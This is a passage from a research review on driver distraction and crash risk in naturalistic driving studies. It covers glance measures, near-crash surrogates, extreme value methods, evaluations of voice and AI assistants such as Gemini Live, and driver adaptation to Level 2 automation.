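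Where drivers looked predicted crash risk better than what they were doing. The best single measure was the share of time the driver's eyes were off the path ahead between three seconds and one second before impact, or before the closest approach in a near-crash. Adding the driver's average glance length and an estimate of how uncertain the driver had become about the traffic improved the prediction.

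Drivers rarely looked away while the gap to the car ahead was already closing. Victor and colleagues found that those who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap began to close and did not look back until it was too late. The researchers call this a mismatch between the length of the glance and the speed at which the situation changes. A one-second glance is long enough to cause a crash if the car ahead brakes hard and the gap is short. In other crashes, drivers looked away when the gap was already closing, often because rain or an obstruction made it hard to see that it was.

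Most of the crashes involved glances shorter than two seconds, the limit in the distraction guidelines. This can happen even if longer glances are riskier, because drivers make so many short ones. If 95 per cent of glances are short and each long one is four times as risky, short glances lead to 83 per cent of the crashes. A two-second limit would remove the riskiest glances but leave most of the crashes. Longer following distances would help prevent the remaining crashes by giving drivers time to recover after a badly timed glance.

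Glances don't fully explain crash risk. Time with eyes off the path explained the risk of handling electronics in general, but not all of the risk of texting. That analysis used only the two seconds around the start of each event, so the better measures might explain more. Some drivers also crashed after watching the road for all of the preceding 12 seconds.

### Road, traffic and driver

A random baseline does not separate the risk of a task from the risk of the circumstances in which people do it, a problem called confounding. Texting will look more dangerous than it is if drivers who text also speed, and safer than it is if they text only on quiet roads.

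A case-crossover study addresses it by comparing drivers with themselves. AAA Foundation's *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* used this design on SHRP 2 crashes. For each crash, the researchers chose up to four six-second clips of the same person driving at a similar speed, on a similar road and in similar traffic, within the previous three months. The estimate for texting was 2.2, well below the 6.1 from the main SHRP 2 analysis:

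| Study | Events | Comparison clips | Odds ratio for texting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klauer and colleagues | Novices' crashes and near-crashes | Random | 3.9 (1.6–9.3) |
| Dingus and colleagues | Crashes | No secondary task | 6.1 |
| Victor and colleagues | Rear-end crashes and near-crashes | Same driver, matched | 5.6 (2.2–14.5) |
| AAA Foundation | Crashes | Same driver, road and traffic | 2.2 (1.1–4.6) |

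For all tasks that involve handling a phone, the AAA Foundation's estimate was 1.8 (1.0 to 3.3). IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, an unadjusted analysis of SHRP 2, put the figure at about 5. The AAA Foundation thinks close matching probably explains why its estimates are lower. If so, people who use phones at the wheel are also at higher risk for other reasons, or use them in riskier conditions. The studies also differed in which crashes and comparison clips they included, so matching may not explain the whole gap. All the texting estimates are above 1, but three of the four come from the same recordings, so those three are not independent.

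Matching can leave little usable data. Suppose an analyst has 500 crashes, each paired with one comparison clip of the same driver. The driver texts in neither recording in 470 pairs and in both recordings in five. Only the other 25 pairs are used to estimate whether texting is more common before a crash, so drivers who never text don't affect the result. The driver texts only before the crash in 18 of these pairs and only in the comparison clip in seven. The odds ratio is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.2.

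Comparing drivers with themselves removes the effect of stable differences such as age, skill and a general taste for risk, but not the effect of things that change from day to day. A driver who is late for work may both speed and send a message about being late, so a calm trip the week before is a poor comparison. Coders can match the two trips on traffic and weather, but not on whether the driver was in a hurry, because they cannot see that.

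Analysts can over-adjust for driver errors. If texting causes a driver to drift out of the lane, the drift is part of the harm, and adjusting for it understates the risk of texting. If the driver was already speeding before picking up the phone, the speeding is a separate cause, and the analyst should adjust for it. Young argues that errors tend to begin before short secondary tasks do, which supports adjusting for the errors. A six-second clip will often be too short to show which came first.

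### Whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes

Studies that count near-crashes have sometimes influenced policy. Dozza reports that truck research combining crashes with near-crashes found that texting raised risk 23-fold, and that this research led the US president to restrict phone use by federal employees in 2009.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used the 100-Car data to test whether near-crashes can substitute for crashes in estimating risk. They proposed two conditions, that near-crashes and crashes have similar causes and that their numbers rise and fall together. If there are ten near-crashes for every crash, with or without a given behaviour, adding near-crashes to the crashes multiplies the counts with and without the behaviour by 11 and leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

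They then calculated odds ratios with and without near-crashes, using 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 17,344 baseline clips:

| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9–12.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.4) |
| Complex secondary task | 5.6 (2.2–14.0) | 4.3 (3.1–5.9) |
| Slippery road | 3.1 (1.8–5.3) | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) |
| Bad weather | 1.8 (0.9–3.6) | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) |
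| Not daylight | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |

Adding near-crashes to the crash data lowered every risk estimate and narrowed every confidence interval. Guo and colleagues conclude that including near-crashes gives conservative results, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is at least as dangerous when only crashes are counted.

Five factors are not many to base a general rule on, especially when rain affects two of them. Only five of the 69 crashes involved a complex secondary task. Except for slippery roads, each combined estimate also lies within the interval for crashes alone, so chance could explain the difference. The difference for slippery roads has a good physical explanation, because a mistake that a driver can recover from on a dry road is more likely to end in a crash on a wet one. The study recorded one crash for every 13 near-crashes on dry roads, one for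 every 7.5 on wet roads, and four crashes and four near-crashes on snow.

Traffic had a similar effect. On open roads there was one crash for every six near-crashes, but in steady, fairly busy traffic there was only one for every 27. A task that drivers do mostly on open roads will therefore look safer in near-crash data than in crash data, and one they do mostly in busy traffic may look more dangerous. Even if the estimates usually understate risk, they are conservative only for identifying dangers, not for supporting a carmaker's argument that a feature adds no risk.

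Crashes and near-crashes differed most in how often drivers reacted, which they did in 95 per cent of near-crashes and 66 per cent of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which the report gives a response, but in only five of 14 crashes. Some difference is inevitable because a near-crash, by definition, requires someone to take evasive action. When the vehicle ahead is stationary, usually only the driver behind can do so.

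Guo and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the driver's reaction comes after the causes they care about, such as distraction. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, replies that failing to react is often the cause. In two large US investigations of crash causes, absent or faulty reactions made up nearly two-thirds of the known driver errors. Knipling has the better argument on distraction, because distracted drivers are dangerous largely for failing to react in time.

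Knipling objects more broadly that minor events differ in kind from the crashes that hurt people. Crashes that killed or clearly injured someone made up 11 per cent of police-reported crashes involving large trucks, but 80 to 90 per cent of the harm. Of the 69 crashes in the 100-Car analysis, police recorded only 12, and five caused injuries. More than half of the 69 involved no other moving vehicle, compared with 8 per cent of the near-crashes, which mostly involved cars ahead or alongside.

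The contrast was sharper in truck studies. Truck drivers took no avoiding action in 44 per cent of serious crashes but only 1.5 per cent of the recorded events. Investigators blamed 3.8 per cent of serious crashes on the truck driver falling asleep, but sleep was the main cause of only one recorded event in 915. Counting such events would therefore be a poor way to measure fatigue.

Some of the statistics in this dispute are weaker than they look. Guo and colleagues report that crashes and near-crashes matched almost perfectly across weather and road surfaces, with R-squared values of 0.99. But most driving takes place on dry roads in clear weather, so both are most common there, and a few large counts can produce such a high R-squared on their own. They also found that each additional near-crash was associated with a 23 per cent rise in a driver's expected number of crashes. Knipling calls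 this a correlation of 0.21, but 0.21 is the coefficient in their regression model, not a correlation. The association between near-crashes and crashes suggests that some people are riskier drivers, whatever the causes of particular crashes.

Knipling accepts that specific near-crashes can stand in for specific crashes, as hard braking can for rear-end collisions in traffic. He argues that researchers should first define the crashes they want to prevent, then weight the recorded events until their profile matches that of those crashes.

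A newer approach is to sort near-crashes by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) compares 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes, rated by hand, with four levels of crash and with baseline clips. It concludes that near-crashes are a valid substitute for crashes when studying events of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes need more work. This supports dropping the mildest near-crashes from an analysis, but it leaves Knipling's main objection open, because extreme crashes do the most harm.

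Both of these tests compared events within a single naturalistic study. *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes* (Dozza, 2020) compared near-crashes with an outside record of injuries, though for bicycles instead of cars. Dozza took 30 near-crashes and 77 baseline moments from recordings of cyclists in Gothenburg and checked whether the Swedish accident database showed a crash at the same place. Four of the near-crashes and eight of the baseline moments were in the same 12-by-20-metre area as a recorded crash. The odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval of 0.1 to 3.6, so the result is compatible with a strong link or none.

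The database search covered only single-vehicle crashes, so any near-crash with a car would have been compared with the wrong kind of crash. The method is more useful than the result because, as Dozza notes, it would work for any vehicle. A large car study could use it to compare its drivers' near-crashes with other drivers' crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

The methods described so far treat a near-crash as a yes-or-no event, while extreme value methods also use how close it came to being a crash. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of floods not yet recorded. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the first extreme value model for linking dangerous events to crashes.

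The analyst starts with a measure that has a clear value at impact, such as time-to-collision, which reaches zero in a crash. The usual next step, described in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), is to negate the measure, so that larger values mean greater danger and a value of zero or more means a crash.

The analyst then selects only the most dangerous moments, either by taking every encounter beyond a threshold, such as less than 1.5 seconds to collision, or by cutting the recording into equal blocks and taking the worst moment in each. Each method has its own family of curves, and the analyst finds the one that best fits the selected moments. Extending that curve to zero, the point of collision, gives the estimated chance of a crash.

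With a threshold, the curve is a generalised Pareto distribution, and the chance that a selected near miss becomes a crash is:

chance of a crash = (1 + shape × threshold ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape)

The scale describes how widely the near misses spread beyond the threshold. The shape describes how quickly the tail thins out, and the formula has a limiting form when the shape is zero. In another invented example, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, the scale is 0.3 seconds, and a year of driving produces 1,000 near misses:

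| Shape | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 148 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Small changes in the curve's shape, which could be hard to distinguish in a modest sample, change the estimate from almost seven crashes a year to none. The estimate also depends on the threshold for a near miss, because a loose threshold includes ordinary driving that has little to do with crashes, while a strict one leaves too few near misses to fit a curve. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses the worst moment in each block partly for this reason. An analyst who uses a threshold also has to avoid counting one long encounter as dozens of near misses.

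The method doesn't require crash records, so it could give an early estimate for a feature too new to have a crash history. Researchers still need real crash counts to check the estimate.

Recent work has mostly applied these methods to places. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies by Anis and colleagues, who used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their later work also counts near misses with roadside objects, which matters because many of the 100-Car crashes involved no other moving vehicle. *NsBM-GAT* uses a neural network to adjust the curve to the traffic, on the grounds that simpler formulas don't account for how vehicles interact. But sensors that track cars from outside cannot show whether a driver was using a touchscreen, so evaluating an interface would still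 require cabin cameras.

The method also assumes that crashes are a more extreme version of the near misses in the sample. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value statistics to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the driver almost ran into the vehicle ahead. This is consistent with the difference in reactions, because a curve fitted only to drivers who braked in time is a poor basis for predicting crashes in which the driver never looked up.

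Victor and colleagues proposed a way to score the crash risk of a recorded event even if the driver avoided a crash. They take the vehicles' movements from the recording and simulate what would have happened if the driver had looked away at other moments and for other lengths of time. The share of simulated drivers who crash gives the event its risk score. The scores depend on the model of how drivers look and brake, and Victor and colleagues say the scores still need validation.

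## Voice and AI assistants: where experiments and naturalistic data disagree

A new voice assistant has no crash history, so researchers first measure how much it slows drivers' responses. They then use older evidence to judge whether that much mental load leads to crashes, but experiments and recordings of ordinary trips give conflicting results on that question.

### The Gemini Live road test

Monk and colleagues tested a pre-release version of Gemini Live on the screen of a 2025 Chevrolet Trailblazer. Their target sample was 24 people, with three women and three men in each of four age bands from 18 to 60. All participants already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. The researchers excluded six people for reasons including driving ability and equipment failure.

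In the map task, drivers followed the route on the screen for five minutes. In the phone task, they called a researcher elsewhere and chatted for about a minute and a half. In the Gemini Live tasks, they tapped the screen twice and either asked a single question or held a conversation of at least two exchanges, on any topic they liked. In the memory task, they judged whether sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" were true, heard a short word after each one, and recalled the words after two to five rounds. The map stayed on during every task, without spoken directions.

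These were the average results, with mental load measured by the share of vibrations that drivers missed:

| Task | Signals missed | Length of each look at the screen | Time between looks | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 29% | 0.58 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Hands-free call | 43% | 0.60 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Gemini Live, one question | 45% | 0.70 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
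| Gemini Live, conversation | 43% | 0.63 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Memory task | 52% | 0.48 seconds | 19.1 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

Drivers' misses and reaction times did not rise with the number of exchanges in a conversation or the minutes elapsed, up to 14 exchanges or six minutes. There was too little data on longer conversations.

Drivers spent the least total time looking at the screen when they asked single questions, but that time made up the largest share of the interaction. Single questions lasted about 35 seconds, and drivers looked at the screen for 16 per cent of that time, compared with about 8 per cent during conversations. The taps needed to start Gemini Live probably explain much of the difference, since they take up more of a short exchange.

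The memory task had the shortest looks at the screen and the longest gaps between them, although it was the most mentally demanding task. Short, widely spaced glances are therefore not evidence that a task leaves drivers with attention to spare. Monk and colleagues describe the gaps as time spent watching the road, but they counted only looks at the screen, so the gaps may include looks at mirrors or out of a side window.

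### From similar load to safe deployment

Monk and colleagues support deploying such assistants. They argue that talking to Gemini Live puts about as much load on drivers as a hands-free call, and that hands-free calls do not raise crash risk.

The comparison with phone calls holds up fairly well for missed signals. Drivers missed 1.4 percentage points more signals when asking Gemini Live a question than when on the phone, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way. Gemini Live could therefore be slightly harder than a call, but the difference is unlikely to be as large as that between the call and the map, where drivers missed 14 points more signals on the call.

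The reaction-time results are less clear. Drivers averaged 0.89 seconds with the map, 0.99 in conversation with Gemini Live and 1.03 in the memory task. Monk and colleagues write that conversations were significantly easier than the memory task on both measures, but the difference in reaction times was not statistically significant. Six participants said Gemini Live took more mental effort than a phone call.

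Drivers missed more than 20 per cent of the signals in every task, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes reaction times alone insufficient for comparison. It is also unclear why drivers missed 29 per cent with only the map to follow. The map may have distracted them, especially without spoken directions, or they may have struggled to feel the vibration in a moving car. The experiment did not include a drive without a task, so it cannot show how much load Gemini Live adds to driving alone.

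The conditions were also easier than many drivers would face. The route avoided highways and heavy traffic, and no participant was over 60. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, older drivers had the most trouble with in-car systems. An experimenter reset Gemini Live when it lost its connection, and when a student driver stopped suddenly ahead, paused the task until the participant felt ready to continue. A driver alone would have to deal with a failed connection and decide when to pause while driving.

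Google paid for the study, helped conceive it and took part in the decision to submit it for publication. Two of the authors were Google employees, and one of them, Gregory Fitch, had earlier led or co-written several of the naturalistic studies that the safety argument is based on. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the paper reports that conversations with Google's own Gemini Live failed NHTSA's 12-second criterion. But an independent team has good reason to repeat the experiment, preferably on a highway and including a drive with no task besides driving.

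### Slower reactions, but no clear rise in crashes

The case against hands-free conversation comes largely from experiments. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) summarised work at the University of Utah, where David Strayer's team recorded drivers' brain waves in an instrumented car. The team found that secondary tasks impaired driving and brain activity even when drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Using in-car voice and communication systems produced the highest mental workload of the tasks tested.

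Monk and colleagues also cite a 2018 review of experiments, which found that reactions to hazards were moderately slower during phone conversations and that talking to a passenger had a similar effect. In Bowie, reactions were about a tenth of a second slower in conversation with Gemini Live than with the map. At 45 mph, a car travels about two metres in that time. The extra distance would rarely matter with a long gap ahead, but it could keep a driver from stopping in time when the gap is short.

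Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance*, looked for the effect on ordinary trips. In 2011 they recorded 204 drivers for an average of 31 days each, recruiting only people who said they talked on the phone while driving at least once a day. The researchers used participants' phone records to identify when calls took place and video to see what kind of phone the driver was using. The drivers spent an estimated 10.6 per cent of their driving time on calls.

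The researchers identified 342 crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts and analysed them in two ways. They calculated odds ratios against "just driving", which meant driving with no visible secondary task. They also compared the number of events per minute with and without phone use, but drivers not using a phone could be eating or doing something else. The table gives both results with 95 per cent intervals, and its event counts are for the odds ratios.

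| Activity | Events | Odds ratio | Ratio of events per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, hand-held | 13 | 0.79 (0.43–1.44) | 0.84 (0.47–1.53) |
| Talking, headset or other portable device | 9 | 0.73 (0.36–1.47) | 1.19 (0.55–2.57) |
| Talking, system built into the car | 6 | 0.71 (0.30–1.66) | 0.61 (0.27–1.41) |
| Handling the phone | 29 | 1.73 (1.12–2.69) | 2.93 (1.90–4.51) |

Handling the phone was the only activity that clearly raised the risk, but more than half of the hands-free calls also involved handling it, for instance to dial or hang up. The low risk figures therefore describe the talking part of a hands-free call and may not apply to the whole call.

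An assistant could reduce risk if drivers used it to avoid such handling or typing an address, but it could add to risk if they used it for conversations they would not otherwise have had. The second possibility is realistic because Exponent describes the version of Gemini it tested as "designed to encourage extended voice-based conversations".

Dingus, Owens and colleagues (2019), in *The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks*, used SHRP 2 recordings of 3,454 drivers and found no increased odds ratio for hands-free phone conversation. For all mainly mental tasks combined, they found no increase relative to all driving but a significant increase relative to "model driving". Most of those tasks were interactions with passengers, so the combined figure is weak evidence about phones. For hand-held phones, FenderBender's *Study hands free devices reduces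 crash risk* (2019), a trade report on the same research, gives a risk of 2 to 3.5 times that of model driving.

The field evidence is mixed. In its unadjusted analysis of SHRP 2, IIHS found that simply talking on a mobile phone significantly raised the odds of a crash when it excluded tyre strikes. *Investigating Drivers' Compensatory Behavior when Using a Mobile Device* (Fitch, Toole and colleagues, 2017) attributes early concern to older studies, which found that phone use quadrupled the risk of crashes causing injury or property damage. Those studies covered phone use generally, so they do not isolate the effect of talking.

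### Why the results might differ

Drivers might compensate for the load of a conversation by slowing down or leaving a larger gap. Fitch, Toole and colleagues tested this by comparing drivers' behavior during calls with their behavior shortly before, and found neither response among truck or car drivers. Truck drivers went about 4 km/h faster during calls, though they changed lanes less often while holding a phone. Drivers may still compensate in ways that speed and distance do not capture, such as falling silent at a junction.

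Fitch, Toole and colleagues think that drivers may instead be safer because they look ahead more when they talk. This explanation fits hand-held calls better than hands-free ones. In slides on the earlier car study, Fitch (2014) reports that drivers looked at the road more than usual during hand-held calls but not during hands-free ones. Fitch suggests that holding a phone to the ear restricts head movement or leaves drivers less able to do other things that require looking. Neither would apply to Gemini Live, and drivers in Bowie looked at the screen more often when using Gemini Live than when following the map.

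Talking may also keep drowsy drivers alert. The best evidence comes from trucks. Fitch, Toole and colleagues cite two truck studies in which hands-free conversation was associated with a lower risk than usual, and an experiment in which people were more alert in the 20 minutes after a call than in the 20 minutes before it. They also found that truck drivers used phones and radios most between 2 and 4 a.m., when people tend to be sleepiest. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they inferred drowsiness from the time of day and how long drivers had slept. A commuter on a short daytime trip would presumably benefit much less.

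Chance is unlikely to explain the lowest risk estimates. Slides from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI, 2014) report an odds ratio of 0.65 for hands-free conversation in one large data set, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.76, based on 194 events. Drivers may really have been safer while talking, or they may have made their calls on safer stretches of road.

Cameras also cannot record mental load. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it, because doing so usually requires equipment or questions that would disturb natural driving. A driver whom coders label as "just driving" may be worrying about work. If so, the comparison is partly between two mental distractions, which would make talking look safer than it is.

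Fitch and colleagues compared calls only with the 46 per cent of baseline clips in which drivers were "just driving", and still found no increase in risk. Including the other clips, which showed visible distractions, could have hidden one. Bálint's *Multitasking additional-to-driving* found that drivers in SHRP 2 had higher odds of a crash or other safety-critical event when they did several secondary tasks at once, especially of running into the vehicle ahead. This matches simulator results. A driver who talks to an assistant while eating may therefore be at greater risk than the figures for talking alone suggest.

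The most important limitation may be the small number of events, since Fitch and colleagues' two hands-free categories together contain only 15. Their combined odds ratio is about 0.72, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.25, so a 25 per cent increase in risk remains possible. For people who talk during 10.6 per cent of their driving, an increase of that size would account for about 2.6 per cent of their events. One study could easily miss an effect that small, though it would cause serious harm across a whole country.

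Fitch and colleagues also tried to test directly whether drivers on the phone reacted late to unexpected events, but they found only 13 such events, too few to analyse. The recordings therefore contain too few situations in which the slower reactions measured in experiments would show.

The two sets of findings can therefore both be correct. Conversation probably slows reactions, but much less than looking away does, and the delay only occasionally matters. The field evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that hands-free talking is as dangerous as typing on a phone, but too weak to show that talking is harmless. An assistant could also prove easier to talk to than a person, because it waits when the driver stops talking, or harder, because it cannot see a hazard on the road and pause.

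### Newer assistants in simulators

Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, report a more favourable result than the Bowie experiment. Forty people drove a moving-base simulator without driving automation and encountered unexpected events. They drove under three conditions: no assistant, an assistant with fixed scripts, and a ChatGPT-based assistant that could hold a continuous conversation. With the ChatGPT assistant, they kept their lane more steadily and varied their acceleration less than in either other condition. They also rated it as more competent than the scripted assistant and trusted it more.

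Steadier driving is weak evidence for Bond and colleagues' suggestion that such assistants could make driving safer. Talking can steady a driver while also slowing reactions, so steadiness shows little about how quickly a driver would notice a pedestrian. In Fitch and colleagues' recordings, drivers drifted out of their lane less often during hand-held calls. Bond and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a verbal task improved lane keeping late in a tiring drive of 80 to 90 minutes. Their own result may therefore reflect relief from boredom, which a simulator is likely to exaggerate.

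Some newer assistants also carry out tasks for the driver. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driver who asks to go to a contact whose address is in an email, with a stop at a fast charger if the battery falls below 10 per cent. The assistant in this example takes 45 seconds to find the contact, read the address, check the battery and plan the route. The researchers, several of whom work for BMW, studied whether the assistant should stay silent meanwhile or report its progress.

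In one study, 45 people in a stationary car tried an assistant that reported its progress and one that worked silently, both with and without a driving task. Progress reports made the assistant seem much faster and moderately improved trust. They also slightly reduced the effort people reported, perhaps because a driver left in silence may wonder whether the system has failed and look at the screen to check. In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, except for unfamiliar or important requests.

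These results are useful for design, but the experiment did not test safety. The car's steering wheel did not work, so participants corrected a steady sideways drift by clicking a mouse, and there was no real traffic. A report that reassured them could still come at a bad moment for a driver joining a motorway. Testing this would require measuring drivers' glances and reactions during the 45-second wait, on a real road or at least in a full simulator.

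### The planned US study of voice commands

NHTSA plans to measure some of these things itself by comparing six voice systems: Android Auto, Apple CarPlay, Google's built-in system and three made by carmakers (Federal Register, 2026). Researchers will put real vehicles into a driving simulator and test 24 people on each system, 144 in total. Participants must be 18 to 70 and already use the system they are testing.

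Each participant will do three tasks by voice and the same three by touchscreen, plus one that only the voice system can do. A typical task is to navigate to a nearby grocery shop and add a petrol station on the way. The researchers will record lane keeping, speed, glances, pupil size, heart rate and responses to a vibrating signal. In the final drive, an obstruction will suddenly come into view while the participant is using voice or touch, chosen at random.

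This surprise is the most valuable part of the plan because it tests a reaction that matters for safety and that researchers cannot safely test on a public road. But each person can be surprised only once. If the groups are equal, 72 people will be using voice and 72 the touchscreen, or 12 people per group for each system. That may be enough to compare voice with touch overall, but probably not to tell which of the six systems is safest.

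In *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, submitted in April 2026, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports mainly objects that the notice does not mention a drive without any task. Without one, the study could show that voice commands are better than a touchscreen, but not how much worse they are than just driving. Consumer Reports also wants a standard mental task for comparison, like the digit task in the Utah experiments. NHTSA has used both in earlier research, and without them the new results would be hard to compare with other researchers' findings.

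Consumer Reports also asked NHTSA to have drivers rate how demanding each task was. The Bowie results support this request. Drivers' median rating for mental effort was the lowest possible for both the map and Gemini Live, yet they missed about 50% more signals with Gemini Live than with the map. Drivers who do not notice the extra load have little reason to stop talking when traffic gets difficult.

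Its remaining criticism is that the planned study's conditions are too favourable. Participants will know their system and practise before each drive, and the plan is to record errors only during that practice. In NHTSA's earlier research, voice systems often misrecognised what drivers said. Repeating or correcting a command may be more distracting than giving it, so a study that leaves out failures would make unreliable systems look better than they are. The Bowie experiment had a similar weakness, because the researchers dropped trials in which Gemini Live lost its connection.

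In a follow-up notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA reports that it received four comments and improved the study in response, but it does not list the changes. It says the changes do not affect its estimate of how much time the study will take up, so a long extra drive is unlikely, though NHTSA could add a short one by cutting something else. The study still needed approval from the White House budget office, which reviews federal surveys and experiments.

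### The missing recordings

Even a well-designed simulator study cannot show how often people talk to an assistant on their own trips, or whether they crash more when they do. The recordings from Fitch and colleagues and from SHRP 2 predate language-model assistants, and Monk and colleagues cite no naturalistic study of one. One may exist, perhaps unpublished inside a company, but the public case for the assistants' safety is currently based on evidence from phone calls and conversations with passengers.

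A study of crash risk would need to be very large. If drivers talk to an assistant for 1 per cent of their driving time, researchers would need roughly 115 crashes and near-crashes during those conversations, and therefore about 11,500 in total, to detect a 20 per cent increase in risk. That total is higher than any published count from SHRP 2.

Researchers would also need to know when drivers were talking to the assistant, which is hard to tell from silent video. Fitch and colleagues solved this problem for phones by matching call records to the recordings. With drivers' consent, Google or a carmaker could similarly provide the times of assistant conversations without revealing what anyone said. Researchers could then at least find out whether drivers wait for quiet stretches of road before they start talking, which would require far fewer drivers than estimating crash risk.

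## Attention and habit under partial automation

Researchers want to know whether drivers watch the road less with a Level 2 system on than when they steer themselves, and whether they watch it even less as they get used to the system. In most recordings of ordinary trips, drivers do more secondary tasks with automation on. But drivers choose when to switch it on, so the recordings alone do not show that automation is the cause.

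### The first studies

Much of the early data came from a project that ran from November 2015 to July 2018, in which NHTSA lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Antin, Klauer and colleagues report in *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation* that the drivers were 25 to 54 years old and commuted around Washington, DC, in cars made by Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo. None of them had driven the borrowed model before, so the recordings show each driver's first month with that car's system.

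Gaspar and Carney (2019) recorded ordinary driving and found that drivers took longer glances away from the road ahead under partial automation. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) contrast this with two other 2019 studies, by Fridman and colleagues and by Hatfield and colleagues, which suggested that drivers kept monitoring the road safely. Both findings could be right, since a driver on an empty road can look away for longer and still look back in time. The evidence that long glances are dangerous also comes from manual driving, where the car does not steer or brake for a driver who looks away.

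*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a study for the AAA Foundation, compared recordings of owners who were used to automation with recordings of people new to it. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, where the three researchers worked, reported that the owners were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. The new users showed a different pattern. Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers first learn the system, then test its limits, and finally may rely on it too much.

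The comparison could not confirm this, because the owners and the new users were different people in different cars. People who pay for automation may already be more inclined to do other things while driving, and some of the cars had only Level 1 features. To test the idea of phases, researchers needed to follow the same drivers over time.

### Drivers switch automation on where driving is easy

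Light motorway traffic suits both automation and texting. If drivers do both there, they will text more with automation on than off, even if automation doesn't cause them to text more.

Drivers use automation more in easy conditions. Strayer and colleagues' 30 Utah commuters used it 73 per cent of the time when interstate driving was easy, but 61 per cent of the time when they faced two or more difficulties at once, such as heavy traffic, rain or roadworks. In Safe-D's study of 47 cars, most Level 2 use took place on motorways, as carmakers intend. The researchers found no sizeable differences between Level 2 use and driving in general by time of day or calendar period, so road type is a more likely source of bias than time of day.

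An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that a driver texts for 6 per cent of the time in free-flowing motorway traffic, 2 per cent in heavy motorway traffic and 1 per cent in town, and that automation makes no difference to any of these figures. In a month, the driver spends ten hours in each setting. Automation is on for eight of the free-flowing hours, two of the heavy-traffic hours and none of the hours in town, where it doesn't work. A researcher could make four comparisons:

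| Driving with automation | Driving without automation | Time spent texting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with it on | All hours with it off | 5.2% and 1.9% | 2.7 |
| Hours with it on | Motorway hours with it off | 5.2% and 2.8% | 1.9 |
| Hours with it on | All motorway hours in a month with it disabled | 5.2% and 4.0% | 1.3 |
| All motorway hours in a month with it enabled | All motorway hours in a month with it disabled | 4.0% and 4.0% | 1.0 |

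Only the last comparison gives the right answer. The first makes automation look as though it nearly triples texting.

Virginia Tech's researchers use a version of the second comparison: they compare driving with Level 2 on to driving when the system was available but the driver had left it off. For their analysis of speed, Antin and colleagues matched each automated stretch with a manual stretch by the same driver, within four hours of the same time of day, on the same kind of day (weekday or weekend) and above 40 mph. This excludes town driving and controls for lasting differences between drivers.

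Matching manual and automated driving by the same driver does not remove the driver's reason for leaving the system off. If a driver steers manually through dense traffic at 45 mph and switches automation on when the road clears, the matched pair comes from two very different situations. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) argue in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that when drivers use a feature only where they feel safe, any mismatch in conditions can mislead researchers about its effects.

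### Changes with hours of use

Klauer, Han and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, used the available-but-off comparison to follow drivers as they gained experience. From the 120 people in NHTSA's loan study, they selected the 82 who had used Level 2 for more than three hours. They divided this use into phases of under three hours, three to eight hours, and over eight hours. They also analysed 33 owners who had driven cars with Level 2 features for between several months and over a year.

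Among the new users, texting and other tasks that SHRP 2 had linked to crashes became more common from phase to phase when the system was on and less common when it was available but off. New users and owners also looked away from the road for longer with the system on.

Texting increased with the system on and decreased with it off, possibly because drivers learned to save their messages for automated stretches. That would produce both trends without any increase in texting overall, whereas growing complacency would not readily explain the decrease. The last phase may also overrepresent enthusiasts, because drivers who disliked the system were unlikely to use it for more than eight hours in a month.

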